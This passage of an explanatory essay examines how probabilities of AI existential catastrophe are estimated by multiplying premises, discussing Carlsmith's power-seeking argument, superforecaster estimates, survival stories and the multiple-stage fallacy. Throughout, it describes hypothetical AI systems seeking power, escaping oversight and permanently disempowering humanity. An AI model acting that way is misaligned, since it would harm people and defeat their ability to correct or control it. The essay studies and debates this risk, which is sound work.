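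Their experiments on forecasting are closer to the AI debate. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events in the following year, showing each student only one version of a question. Half estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and gave 2.2 percent on average. The other half estimated the probability of a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood, and gave 3.1 percent. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a 0.14 percent chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another gave a 0.47 percent chance to the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland.

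The two groups' estimates can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. The story about Poland may have led the second group to estimate too high. The first group may also have estimated too low because they didn't think of Poland. Likewise, people who can't picture how we would lose control of AI might estimate the probability too low when asked about it without a scenario.

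*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes the rise of superintelligence month by month. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its research, Chinese spies steal one of its models, and in one of the two endings AI wipes out humanity. If readers respond as the analysts in Istanbul did, the dates, the theft and the office politics will make the catastrophe seem more likely, even though each added detail makes the scenario less likely to come true in full.

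Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity this century. If it does, she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it will happen by 2030, and if it happens by then, a 30 percent chance that a theft like the one in *AI 2027* will come first. The detailed version then has a probability of 10 percent × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.9 percent. A critic who proved that no such theft will happen would refute that version, but the reader would still put the general danger at about 9 percent. Sceptics can reasonably doubt *AI 2027* as a prediction, but they need another argument against the claim that people could lose control of AI in some way.

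Eliezer Yudkowsky also warned about this effect in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but that people who relied mainly on them to estimate probabilities could be badly misled.

### Carlsmith's six premises

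The general argument has far fewer parts than a month-by-month scenario. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set it out as six premises and gave a probability for each. He was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on existential risk.

His argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people. All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and he estimates each probability assuming that the earlier premises are true.

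| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause over 1 trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
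| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result, about 5 percent, covers both extinction and futures in which people survive but AI systems have permanently taken power from them. It leaves out misuse, and Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which AI seeks power but one of the premises is false.

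The third and fifth premises, both at 40 percent, reduce the product most. On the third, Carlsmith expected that removing every tendency to seek power would be very difficult, but he thought that training against visible power-seeking might help a lot and that ordinary testing would expose many faults before anyone used the system. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the end of human control. Such damage might also frighten governments into acting, as nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States. He didn't go below 40 percent because a world that had already allowed so much damage would be in serious trouble.

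In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, but he didn't include new figures for the separate premises. If the first premise were certain and nothing else changed, the product would be 7.9 percent. If the second were certain as well, it would be 9.9 percent. So greater confidence that people will build such systems can't account for the whole increase. He must also have become more worried about a later premise or about catastrophes that the six premises don't cover. Anyone who raises only the first two probabilities because of progress in AI since 2021, and otherwise keeps his original numbers, also can't get above 9.9 percent.

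Modest changes to the premises' probabilities have a large combined effect. Raising the first five by ten percentage points each and the last to 99 percent gives 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.99, or about 12.5 percent. Lowering the first five by ten points each and leaving the last unchanged gives about 1.8 percent. Hardly anyone could defend 40 percent for the third premise against 30 or 50, yet shifts of that size in five premises change the result about sevenfold.

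Carlsmith tried low and high values and got results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He also admitted that his best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. These ranges support the objection that such estimates are too unstable to guide policy. They give less support to the claim that the assumptions multiply to almost nothing, since even the low end is about 1 in 100.

The whole scenario he described also struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions are generally wrong. He noted, too, that he mostly discussed AI with friends and colleagues, who were far more worried about it than most people. He tried to adjust his estimates for both concerns but found it difficult.

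### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to assess the same premises. Superforecasters have a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Carlsmith describes the project, which his employer funded, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecasters first worked alone and later challenged one another on a shared platform. The table gives the medians of their final estimates from May 2023.

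| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's product so far | Superforecasters' product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 20.8% | 41.8% |
| 4. Over 1 trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
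| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their estimates imply a 42 percent chance, twice his figure, that people will be able to build powerful AI systems, will be eager to do so, and will find safe versions much harder to make. But they were more hopeful that people would prevent a disaster, so the two products are close once the fourth premise is included. Both sides put the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI at around one in ten.

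Their disagreement over the fifth premise affects the result most. Carlsmith thought such a disaster would lead to a permanent loss of human power in 40 percent of cases, while the superforecasters thought it would in 5 percent, which changes the result by a factor of eight. The disagreement is about how people would respond to a serious failure, and has little to do with whether powerful AI is science fiction.

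The gap between Carlsmith and the forecasters, in percentage points, is widest on the sixth premise. Carlsmith considers that question largely ethical, because people who agree on every fact about a future ruled by AI may still disagree about how bad it would be, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Without the sixth premise, his estimate is 5.4 percent and theirs is 0.5 percent.

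When asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave 1 percent, five times the product of their median answers to the separate questions. We should expect some difference, because those medians can come from different people, so their product may not match anyone's opinion. The superforecasters may also have rated some steps too low, a question that is part of the dispute over the multiple-stage fallacy.

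On a simpler, two-step question, the superforecasters gave a 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6 percent chance that such a system would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. These multiply to 2.4 percent. The later deadline may explain much of the difference from the previous estimate, but having fewer steps may also contribute.

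Carlsmith wrote that the superforecasters' estimates, along with other evidence, had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he did not move far towards theirs. He found little in their written arguments to persuade him, and he doubted how much their record on shorter-term questions should count for a forecast about 2070. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people rate the risk lower than he does.

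### Why nobody can simply count the premises

An appendix to Carlsmith's report gives a version of the argument with three premises, half as many as the original. They are that systems of the relevant kind become possible and affordable (65 percent), that safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35 percent), and that the unsafe ones disempower humans on a catastrophic scale (20 percent). The product is 4.6 percent, nearly the same as before. Carlsmith still accounts for incentives by lowering the probability of the second premise from 40 to 35 percent, because the short version no longer assumes that strong incentives exist.

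The list could also be longer. Carlsmith included planning and strategic awareness in his definition of the systems in his first premise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) presents a closely related argument in which the pursuit of goals over long periods and a system's awareness of being an AI are separate claims. A critic counting assumptions would get a different total from each version, even though the danger is much the same.

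Anyone can split any claim in this way. "The library will open tomorrow" assumes that the librarian wakes up, that she has her key, that the lock works, and that the building hasn't burned down. If there are fifty such assumptions, each with a probability of 99.9 percent, the library still has a 95 percent chance of opening. A claim with a single assumption can be far less likely, such as the claim that a particular lottery ticket will win. If the conditional probabilities are right, splitting a step in two doesn't change the result, because the two new probabilities multiply to the original one.

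The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, state the case for AI risk in two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If they do, they will destroy humanity.

They then describe four "survival stories", or ways humanity might survive. In two, the first premise is false because AI never becomes that powerful, and in the other two, the second is false because powerful AI doesn't destroy us.

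| Survival story | What has to happen | Difficulty they raise |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Recent progress, money and talent suggest that AI will keep improving |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | The whole world has to join, although each country gains by continuing |
| Alignment | The systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity | Their goals are likely to conflict with human goals, partly because resources are scarce |
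| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Every safeguard can fail, and the systems grow more powerful |

Cappelen and colleagues compare the stories to a series of biased coins. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity has to toss the second, and so on. Destruction requires four tails, so its probability is the product of the four chances of failure, each given that the earlier stories have failed. Someone who gives the stories 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent chances of success gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent. They work through five such characters:

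| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These percentages show what the characters' various opinions imply and are not measurements. They range from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 3, and they aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5 percent. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, and they count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives, though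 Carlsmith might.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. How confident she must be depends on what level of risk counts as significant. To get the probability of destruction down to 1 percent, she has to give each of the four survival stories about a 68 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, which is optimistic but hardly absurd. To get it down to 0.1 percent, she has to give each about 82 percent. If she relies on only one story, she has to be 99 or 99.9 percent sure of it.

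The long period matters most for oversight. If AI had a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity every year, the total risk over a thousand years would be 63 percent. An optimist can reply that safety might improve. If the yearly risk started at 0.1 percent and fell by a hundredth of its value each year, the total would stay below 10 percent forever. Cappelen and colleagues accept that AI may help make AI safer, but they expect uneven progress, with dangerous periods when new abilities advance faster than the safeguards. So the disagreement is about whether safety can keep up with ability, which matters more than the number of survival stories.

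The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list of stories may be incomplete. Humanity might also survive, for example, because well-behaved AI systems keep dangerous ones in check. Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add this as a fifth story and accepted that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, although they doubted that it is much too high. If the fifth story had an even chance of success once the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent would fall to about 3.1 percent. Carlsmith's product, by contrast, is too low, because a catastrophe could happen without all six of his premises being true. Cappelen and colleagues also said that they don't regard their four stories as "uniquely correct", so other people can divide up the future differently.

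### What the objector owes

Someone who objects only that AI risk rests on six assumptions has said almost nothing about how probable it is. Six assumptions at 99 percent each multiply to 94 percent, while six at 50 percent multiply to less than 2 percent. To make the objection substantive, they have to say which assumptions are doubtful, how probable those are, and what each probability is conditional on.

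The Salon article that complained of "hypotheticals stacked on hypotheticals" named two assumptions but gave no probabilities for them. Giving each a 50 percent chance would still leave a 25 percent chance of disaster. The first assumption, about language models, is also narrower than the argument requires, because some other method could produce dangerous systems even if language models turned out to be a dead end. An objector who rejects a premise should therefore check whether the conclusion could be true without it.

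A complete objection can be short. Someone might say, "I accept Carlsmith's first four numbers. But once AI had done a trillion dollars of damage, governments would shut down the data centres, so I put his fifth premise at 2 percent." That lowers the result to about 0.26 percent. Others can check the reason by looking at how governments have responded to earlier disasters and whether AI could keep running despite a shutdown order. The superforecasters' numbers fit this kind of objection.

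The words "once AI had done a trillion dollars of damage" are essential. Suppose a different objector thinks there is a 5 percent chance, all things considered, that AI will permanently disempower humanity. If he enters that 5 percent for the fifth premise, he gets about 0.6 percent. He has counted his doubts about the first four premises twice, because the 5 percent already included them.

The same demands apply to someone who says that humanity will be fine. Kate Vredenburgh observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that people usually take humanity's survival for granted and ask what could end it, whereas Cappelen and colleagues take its destruction for granted and ask what could prevent it. Whichever outcome is taken for granted, the case for the other looks like a stack of assumptions.

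Someone who expects people to switch off a dangerous system, for instance, assumes that they will notice the danger in time, that the switch will work, that whoever controls it will be willing to use it, and that nobody will turn the system back on. If each assumption has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the plan has about a 66 percent chance of working. Someone who expects a worldwide ban assumes that governments will agree on the danger, give up the profits and military advantages of AI, and catch anyone who cheats. Optimists need only one of these plans to succeed, but they should write down the assumptions of each plan and give them probabilities, as they ask people who warn of the risk to do.

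## How multiplying assumptions misleads in both directions

Someone can list every assumption, give each a probability, multiply correctly and still get a badly wrong answer. The best-known example comes from an American election.

### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame in which the party would try to stop him. Silver assumed a 50 percent chance at each stage, which multiplies to about 1.6 percent, and rounded the result to 2 percent (reproduced in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom*, 2015). Morris (2016) recalls that Silver and his team compared Trump to earlier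 flimsy candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann.

Trump won the nomination, but that alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 2 percent probability sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, offers a better test. By late March 2016, Trump had survived four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance that he would survive the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 75 percent. According to the entry, a low forecast may have been reasonable in August. The likelier mistake was to think that if Trump survived four stages, he would still have only an even chance at each of the last two.

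The test is imperfect because traders in March knew how Trump had won and by how much, whereas Silver had to allow for every way he might get that far, including by narrow margins. That could explain part of the gap between 25 and 75 percent.

Silver decided in May 2016 that he had made "a big mistake". In a passage quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 2 or 5 percent had been too low but that 10 or 15 percent would have been "entirely appropriate". Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that he said the early forecasts had not come from a statistical model. To get 10 or 15 percent from six equal stages, he would have needed about 68 or 73 percent for each. Hardly anyone can tell whether a candidate's chance of surviving "heightened scrutiny" is 50 or 70 percent, but using 70 instead of 50 for all six stages makes the result more than seven times as large.

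### Yudkowsky's three errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast as his main example of the multiple-stage fallacy, and he described three errors that usually produce it.

The first is failing to update on the earlier steps. To estimate Trump's chance of surviving the fifth stage, a forecaster has to imagine that he has already survived four and ask what sort of candidate could have done that. For example, suppose 10,000 candidates look like Trump in August 2015. A thousand are strong campaigners with a 90 percent chance of surviving each stage, and the other 9,000 are weak ones with a 40 percent chance. Nobody can tell them apart in advance.

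| Stage | Strong candidates left | Weak candidates left | Share of the remaining candidates who survive this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 3,600 | 45% |
| 2 | 810 | 1,440 | 50% |
| 3 | 729 | 576 | 58% |
| 4 | 656 | 230 | 68% |
| 5 | 590 | 92 | 77% |
| 6 | 531 | 37 | 83% |

No candidate improves, but the survival rate rises from 45 to 83 percent because the weak ones drop out. Of the 10,000 candidates, 568 win, or 5.7 percent. A forecaster who correctly estimates 45 percent for the first stage and uses it for all six would expect only 83 winners.

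Silver certainly knew the rule about conditional probabilities, but knowing the rule doesn't fully protect anyone from estimating them badly. Yudkowsky suspects that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one happen.

The second error is to treat steps as required when the outcome can happen without them. Multiplying gives the probability that every step on the list happens. Trump never had to win a convention fight in the sixth stage because he had collected enough delegates in the fifth to avoid one.

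The third is a reluctance to give high probabilities. Arbital breaks the market's 75 percent down into roughly an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of surviving the convention after that. A forecaster who said 90 percent in public might have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who know how often people are wrong when they feel sure. But someone who never goes above 80 percent for any step can't give a ten-step event more than an 11 percent chance, however certain it is. Anyone who wants a low answer can also get one by adding more steps.

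These errors make a conclusion seem too improbable, the opposite of the conjunction fallacy, which led Tversky and Kahneman's students to rate a detailed description as too probable. Arbital warns that people who have read about that fallacy may find a long chain of multiplied probabilities especially persuasive. Yudkowsky advised giving up this style of reasoning altogether, calling it "a doomed methodology".

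### Kaufman's defence of breaking a problem into steps

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics will work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", and Kaufman answered each charge in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

Kaufman had used conditional probabilities. For instance, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business was the chance that it would fail if society did not collapse. He had left out other routes to revival because he thought them negligible. He also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before he started what probability would persuade him to sign up. He admitted that his first version had so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75 percent chance of failure, which he later corrected. He did agree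 with Yudkowsky that it is very hard to update far enough on events one has only imagined, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

Kaufman still recommends the method, because listing the steps makes a forecaster think about each one and helps against the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do. He gives the example of the conversion funnel, the series of steps between, say, seeing an advertisement and buying the product. He says that estimating each step works a lot better than guessing the final rate of sales.

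A conversion funnel is an unusually easy case, though, because a company can measure the conditional probabilities by counting how many customers reach each step and how many go on to the next. Funnels show that the method works when people have good numbers, but nobody can measure such numbers for Carlsmith's premises.

Yudkowsky's evidence is also thin. His two examples are a forecast that failed and a forecast about a technology that nobody has yet shown to work or not. Kaufman asked readers for more examples, including successes, because two cases cannot show whether the method usually helps or hurts. An analyst writing in 2023 believes the method gives systematically low answers, but had seen no good evidence of this from past forecasts.

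Some people who accept Yudkowsky's warning about the multiple-stage fallacy complain that others remember only the name and dismiss calculations just because they have several stages. The chain rule of probability holds for any number of stages, so a substantive objection has to identify a step that was given too low a probability or a route to the outcome that the calculation leaves out.

Max Harms, in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, tries to do this. Harms, an alignment researcher, is answering a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger describes five things that could save humanity from misaligned AI:

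- People never build superintelligent agents (10 percent).
- Ordinary training turns out to make them safe (70 percent).
- Better alignment methods succeed where ordinary training fails (70 percent).
- A near miss frightens people into shutting the systems down (60 percent).
- The systems are unable to defeat humanity (20 percent).

Catastrophe requires all five protections to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, because he had estimated each figure on the assumption that the earlier protections had failed.

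Harms replies that saying so doesn't make the figures right. The second and third protections show why he might be right. If ordinary training fails, alignment is probably harder than people had hoped, so better methods are also less likely to succeed. Cutting their chance of success from 70 to 50 percent raises the result to 4.3 percent. If the same failure also suggests that people are careless, and the chance of a shutdown falls from 60 to 40 percent, the result rises to 6.5 percent. The blogger may already have allowed for this when he chose his numbers, but readers can't tell from the numbers alone.

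Harms also describes routes to catastrophe that the five stages miss. A single rogue AI might hold humanity hostage with a weapon even if most AI systems are aligned, or people might gradually lose their power to AI competitors without any system attacking them. The blogger had counted misuse separately, at 8 percent.

### Correlated premises

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and most gave their own probability for each of his six premises. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. The 2023 analysis examined whether reviewers who rated one premise as likely tended to rate the others as likely too. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises, 13 were positive. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely and independent, 13 or more would be positive only about 0.4 percent of the time.

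The author warned readers to put almost no trust in this calculation. The 15 correlations come from the same six sets of answers, so they are not independent. The 0.4 percent is the probability of such a result if there is no pattern, not the probability that there is no pattern. The author had also left out one reviewer, had spread three answers from Nate Soares over the six premises, and wondered whether the article would have included the result if it had pointed the other way.

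Even if this result were reliable, it would show only that people who expect powerful AI soon also tend to expect alignment to be hard and governments to respond badly, not that any of these things causes another. The author thinks these opinions matter anyway because they reflect general beliefs, such as that technology advances in sudden jumps. If the first three premises come true, the people with those beliefs will have been right three times, and a sceptic should trust them more about the fourth. Likewise, an investor who has lost money betting against the market on three companies should hesitate before betting against it on a fourth.

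Correlated opinions also distort group forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives each of six premises 90 percent and another gives each 10 percent. Their overall estimates are 53 percent and one in a million, which average to about 27 percent. But averaging their answers premise by premise gives 50 percent for each premise, and the product is only 1.6 percent. This may help explain why the superforecasters' median answers on Carlsmith's premises multiplied to less than their direct estimate, even if no individual forecaster committed the fallacy.

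### Starting from what safety requires

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, worried that Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate came mostly from the form of the argument. He wrote that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps end up near 1 in 2^n. That is about 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three, with Carlsmith's estimate in between.

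Soares tested this on himself with two versions of Carlsmith's argument. For the three-premise version he gave probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. For the six-premise version he quickly chose 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent. Doubling the number of premises lowered his answer by eight percentage points, although his opinion hadn't changed.

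Carlsmith got about 5 percent from both the long and the short version of his argument. This is evidence against the worry that using more steps lowers the estimate, since the short version should then have come out much higher. However, he already knew the first result when he chose the second set of numbers, so he may have aimed for it without meaning to.

Soares also objects to the way Carlsmith frames the argument, in which catastrophe needs six things to go wrong and humanity is safe if any one of them doesn't. He thinks it is more natural to say that survival needs several things to go right. For example, people might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and deal with it competently. Someone who gives these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent and multiplies them gets a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares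 offered the figures as an illustration and said they were not his own.

Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether survival needs all three. For instance, people might solve an easy problem in ten years. Suppose humanity certainly survives when all three conditions hold, and still survives half the time when at least one doesn't. Its chance of survival is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or about 61 percent. Treating helpful conditions as required is the second of Yudkowsky's errors, but here it supports the opposite conclusion by making survival look too unlikely.

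Carlsmith also denied that the choice of form is arbitrary. The claim that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, really does require several unlikely events. He wrote that a good argument has as many separate parts as the claim itself. If one hidden factor connects the parts, it should become a separate premise. In Silver's case, the forecaster should have asked how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith did say he was considering changing his fifth premise, because a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may also be one in which it can take over.

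Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, made the related objection that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to imagine one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it will cause a disaster. Safety requires every developer to avoid the disaster, including developers who don't exist yet. Lifland wanted forecasters to ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody will release AI that disempowers people, much as good players of strategy board games try to reach positions from which they will probably win. Lifland's own figures for the six premises multiply to 30 percent.

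Carlsmith accepted that such a state is important, but thought that asking how to secure a good future would bring in too much else, such as misuse and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland's point can be made without those topics. If 20 developers each have an independent 95 percent chance of never releasing a dangerous system, the chance that none of them ever releases one is only 36 percent. If they all use the same safety methods and succeed or fail together, the chance is 95 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on how similar the developers are, and nothing in Carlsmith's list would lead a reader to consider this.

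### Hanania's eight reasons for doubt

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the political writer Richard Hanania multiplies probabilities to defend scepticism. He had long found the arguments for AI doom somewhat compelling but felt they were wrong. He reconciles the two by arguing that sceptics need only one of their arguments to be correct. If there are ten arguments against doom and each has a 20 percent chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. He then lists eight reasons that don't sound crazy to him, with probabilities he admits he made up.

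| Reason for doubt | Chance that it is true | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Greater intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns | 25% | 75% |
| 2. Alignment turns out to be fairly trivial | 30% | 70% |
| 3. AI seeks power only if people program it to | 25% | 75% |
| 4. AI will simply be benevolent | 10% | 90% |
| 5. AI will find it useful to negotiate with people and keep them around | 10% | 90% |
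| 6. AI systems will keep one another in check | 10% | 90% |
| 7. AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% | 65% |
| 8. People are fundamentally mistaken about what intelligence is | 35% | 65% |

The figures in the last column multiply to 12 percent, which Hanania takes as the chance that the doomers are right. He then allows a 40 percent chance that nobody could prevent the catastrophe and a 40 percent chance that politics would stop people from doing so. That leaves 0.12 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 4 percent, for a catastrophe that people could do something about. The chance of catastrophe on his figures is still 12 percent, because the last step only separates out the part that people can prevent.

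Hanania is right that many weak objections can add up to a strong case, so showing that the sceptics' average argument is poor doesn't refute them. But the 12 percent depends on treating the eight reasons as independent. Without that assumption, the same figures allow a wide range of answers.

Among 100 equally likely futures, reason 7 is true in 35, reason 8 in 35 and reason 2 in 30. If those groups don't overlap, they cover all 100 futures, so the chance that every reason fails is 0 percent. At the other extreme, reasons 7 and 8 could be true in the same 35 futures, with the other reasons true only within those 35. Every reason then fails in the remaining 65 futures, so the chance is 65 percent. It can't be higher, because reason 7 alone is true in 35.

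Hanania himself gives grounds for moving away from 12 percent. He suggests that reason 3 is only a special case of reason 2, and says that reasons 1 and 8 are close to each other. If reason 3 is true only when reason 2 is, and reason 1 only when reason 8 is, then reasons 1 and 3 add nothing to the calculation. Removing them and treating the other six as independent raises the answer to 22 percent. Reasons that exclude each other would lower it instead.

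He expects that listing every way to solve alignment would further weaken the case for doom, but it shouldn't if he is careful. Suppose he splits reason 2 into three independent ways alignment might be easy, and gives each a modest 20 percent. The chance that at least one is true is then 49 percent, up from the 30 percent he started with. That increase comes from the splitting, just as Silver's extra doubt came from the number of stages. To stay at 30 percent, he would have to give each about 11 percent.

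There is also a gap between the reasons and the conclusion. Hanania assumes that humanity is safe if one reason is true and doomed if all are false, but neither has to be so. Intelligence might have diminishing returns, and AI systems could still overpower people because there are billions of copies working day and night. On the sixth reason, Hanania himself says only that rival AI systems would create opportunities for humanity as well as dangers. In the other direction, all eight reasons could fail and people might still catch a dangerous system in time, which is not on his list. The full calculation is:

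P(catastrophe) = P(all reasons fail) × P(catastrophe if they all fail) + P(at least one holds) × P(catastrophe if at least one holds)

Hanania's 12 percent assumes that catastrophe is certain if every reason fails and impossible if any of them holds. If catastrophe followed only half the time when every reason failed, the total would fall to 6 percent. If it always followed, and there was also a 10 percent chance of catastrophe when at least one reason held, the total would rise to about 21 percent.

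A reader's comment beneath the essay reverses the argument, saying that AI could kill everyone in many ways, each with some probability, and only one of them has to happen. With ten independent ways at 20 percent each, Hanania's formula gives an 89 percent chance of doom. The same arithmetic supports both conclusions equally well, so the conclusion should depend on the reasons for each percentage and on how the items on the list are related. Hanania thinks 4 percent is high enough that some people should work on the problem.

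### When the worried side multiplies

People who warn of AI often say that the case for doom is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough. They rarely multiply a list of dangers. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's six conditions, which must all be met, with a disjunctive argument that Soares published in 2022. A long list of possible failures can make disaster seem almost certain even if nobody has estimated how likely any of them is.

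In one of Zack Davis's imaginary conversations about AI risk, a pessimist argues that people will have only one chance to get alignment right, when AI becomes stronger than they are. He supposes that two dozen things will change at that point. Even if researchers foresee most of them, he says, some of their solutions will fail the first time, and one failure is fatal. An optimist asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If each of 24 solutions has a 95 percent chance of working and they are independent, the chance that all work is only 29 percent. For a 90 percent chance overall, each would need about a 99.6 percent chance, which sounds absurdly confident.

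The optimist points to programs that make pictures. The same training helped these programs learn what hands and birds look like and which colours and compositions people enjoy, though someone could once have argued that these were too many separate problems to solve at once. If one good method would likewise handle most of the 24 changes, the solutions will tend to succeed together, and the chance that all of them work could be as high as 95 percent. If the failures are instead spread out so that there is always at least one, the chance is zero.

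One reader objected that developers did not get picture programs right the first time and didn't need to, because a bad picture harms nobody. That is a good reply to the comparison, but it doesn't justify the multiplication, because the pessimist still has to say whether the 24 problems share a solution. Another argument in the discussion helps him somewhat. If a team keeps discovering problems only after they occur, and then fixes them, its record is evidence that it will also fail to anticipate the next one, while a team that has repeatedly prevented problems deserves more confidence. The record can therefore raise or lower the later probabilities, but in Davis's conversation the pessimist doesn't look at it and answers only that the question is stupid.

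Harms, who is very worried about AI, gives a similar example against his own side. Suppose someone says that humanity has to survive AI in each of the next hundred years, starting in 2026, and gives each year a 99 percent chance of survival because that sounds cautious. The result is a 63 percent chance of doom over the century. That would be correct if the risk really were 1 percent every year, but the person chose the number without asking what the world would be like in 2093, after 67 years of living safely with superintelligence.

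### Checking a calculation

A reader who meets a chain of probabilities, from either side, can check it in six steps:

1. Write down the exact outcome and the deadline. For each step, ask whether the outcome could happen without it. If so, estimate the other routes and add them.
2. Before estimating a step, imagine that all the earlier ones have happened and ask what would best explain that. Then give the probability in that world.
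3. Look for one factor that affects several steps, such as how hard alignment is. Make it a premise, and do the calculation once with it true and once with it false. Weight the two results by how likely the factor is.
4. Merge two neighbouring steps and estimate the combined step afresh, without looking at the old product. If the final answer changes a lot, at least one of the estimates is wrong.
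5. If the calculation assumes independence, work out the highest and lowest answers possible without it, as with Hanania's 0 and 65 percent.
6. Make a second list for the opposite outcome. The two probabilities have to add up to 100 percent. Someone who accepts both Carlsmith's 5 percent for catastrophe and the illustrative 22.5 percent for survival has 72.5 percent left over, and needs to change at least one of the lists.

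## Burden of proof, failed prophecies and acting under uncertainty

Two people can check each other's arithmetic and still reach different probabilities, and one of them then often says that the other has to prove the case. Hanania puts the burden on "the side that has an elaborate story to tell", and notes that people can dismiss most science fiction as a forecast without knowing exactly where each book goes wrong. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) that the people who expect AI to destroy humanity need a more convincing case. Price thinks the sceptics need a more convincing case, because ignoring a real existential danger would be the worse mistake.

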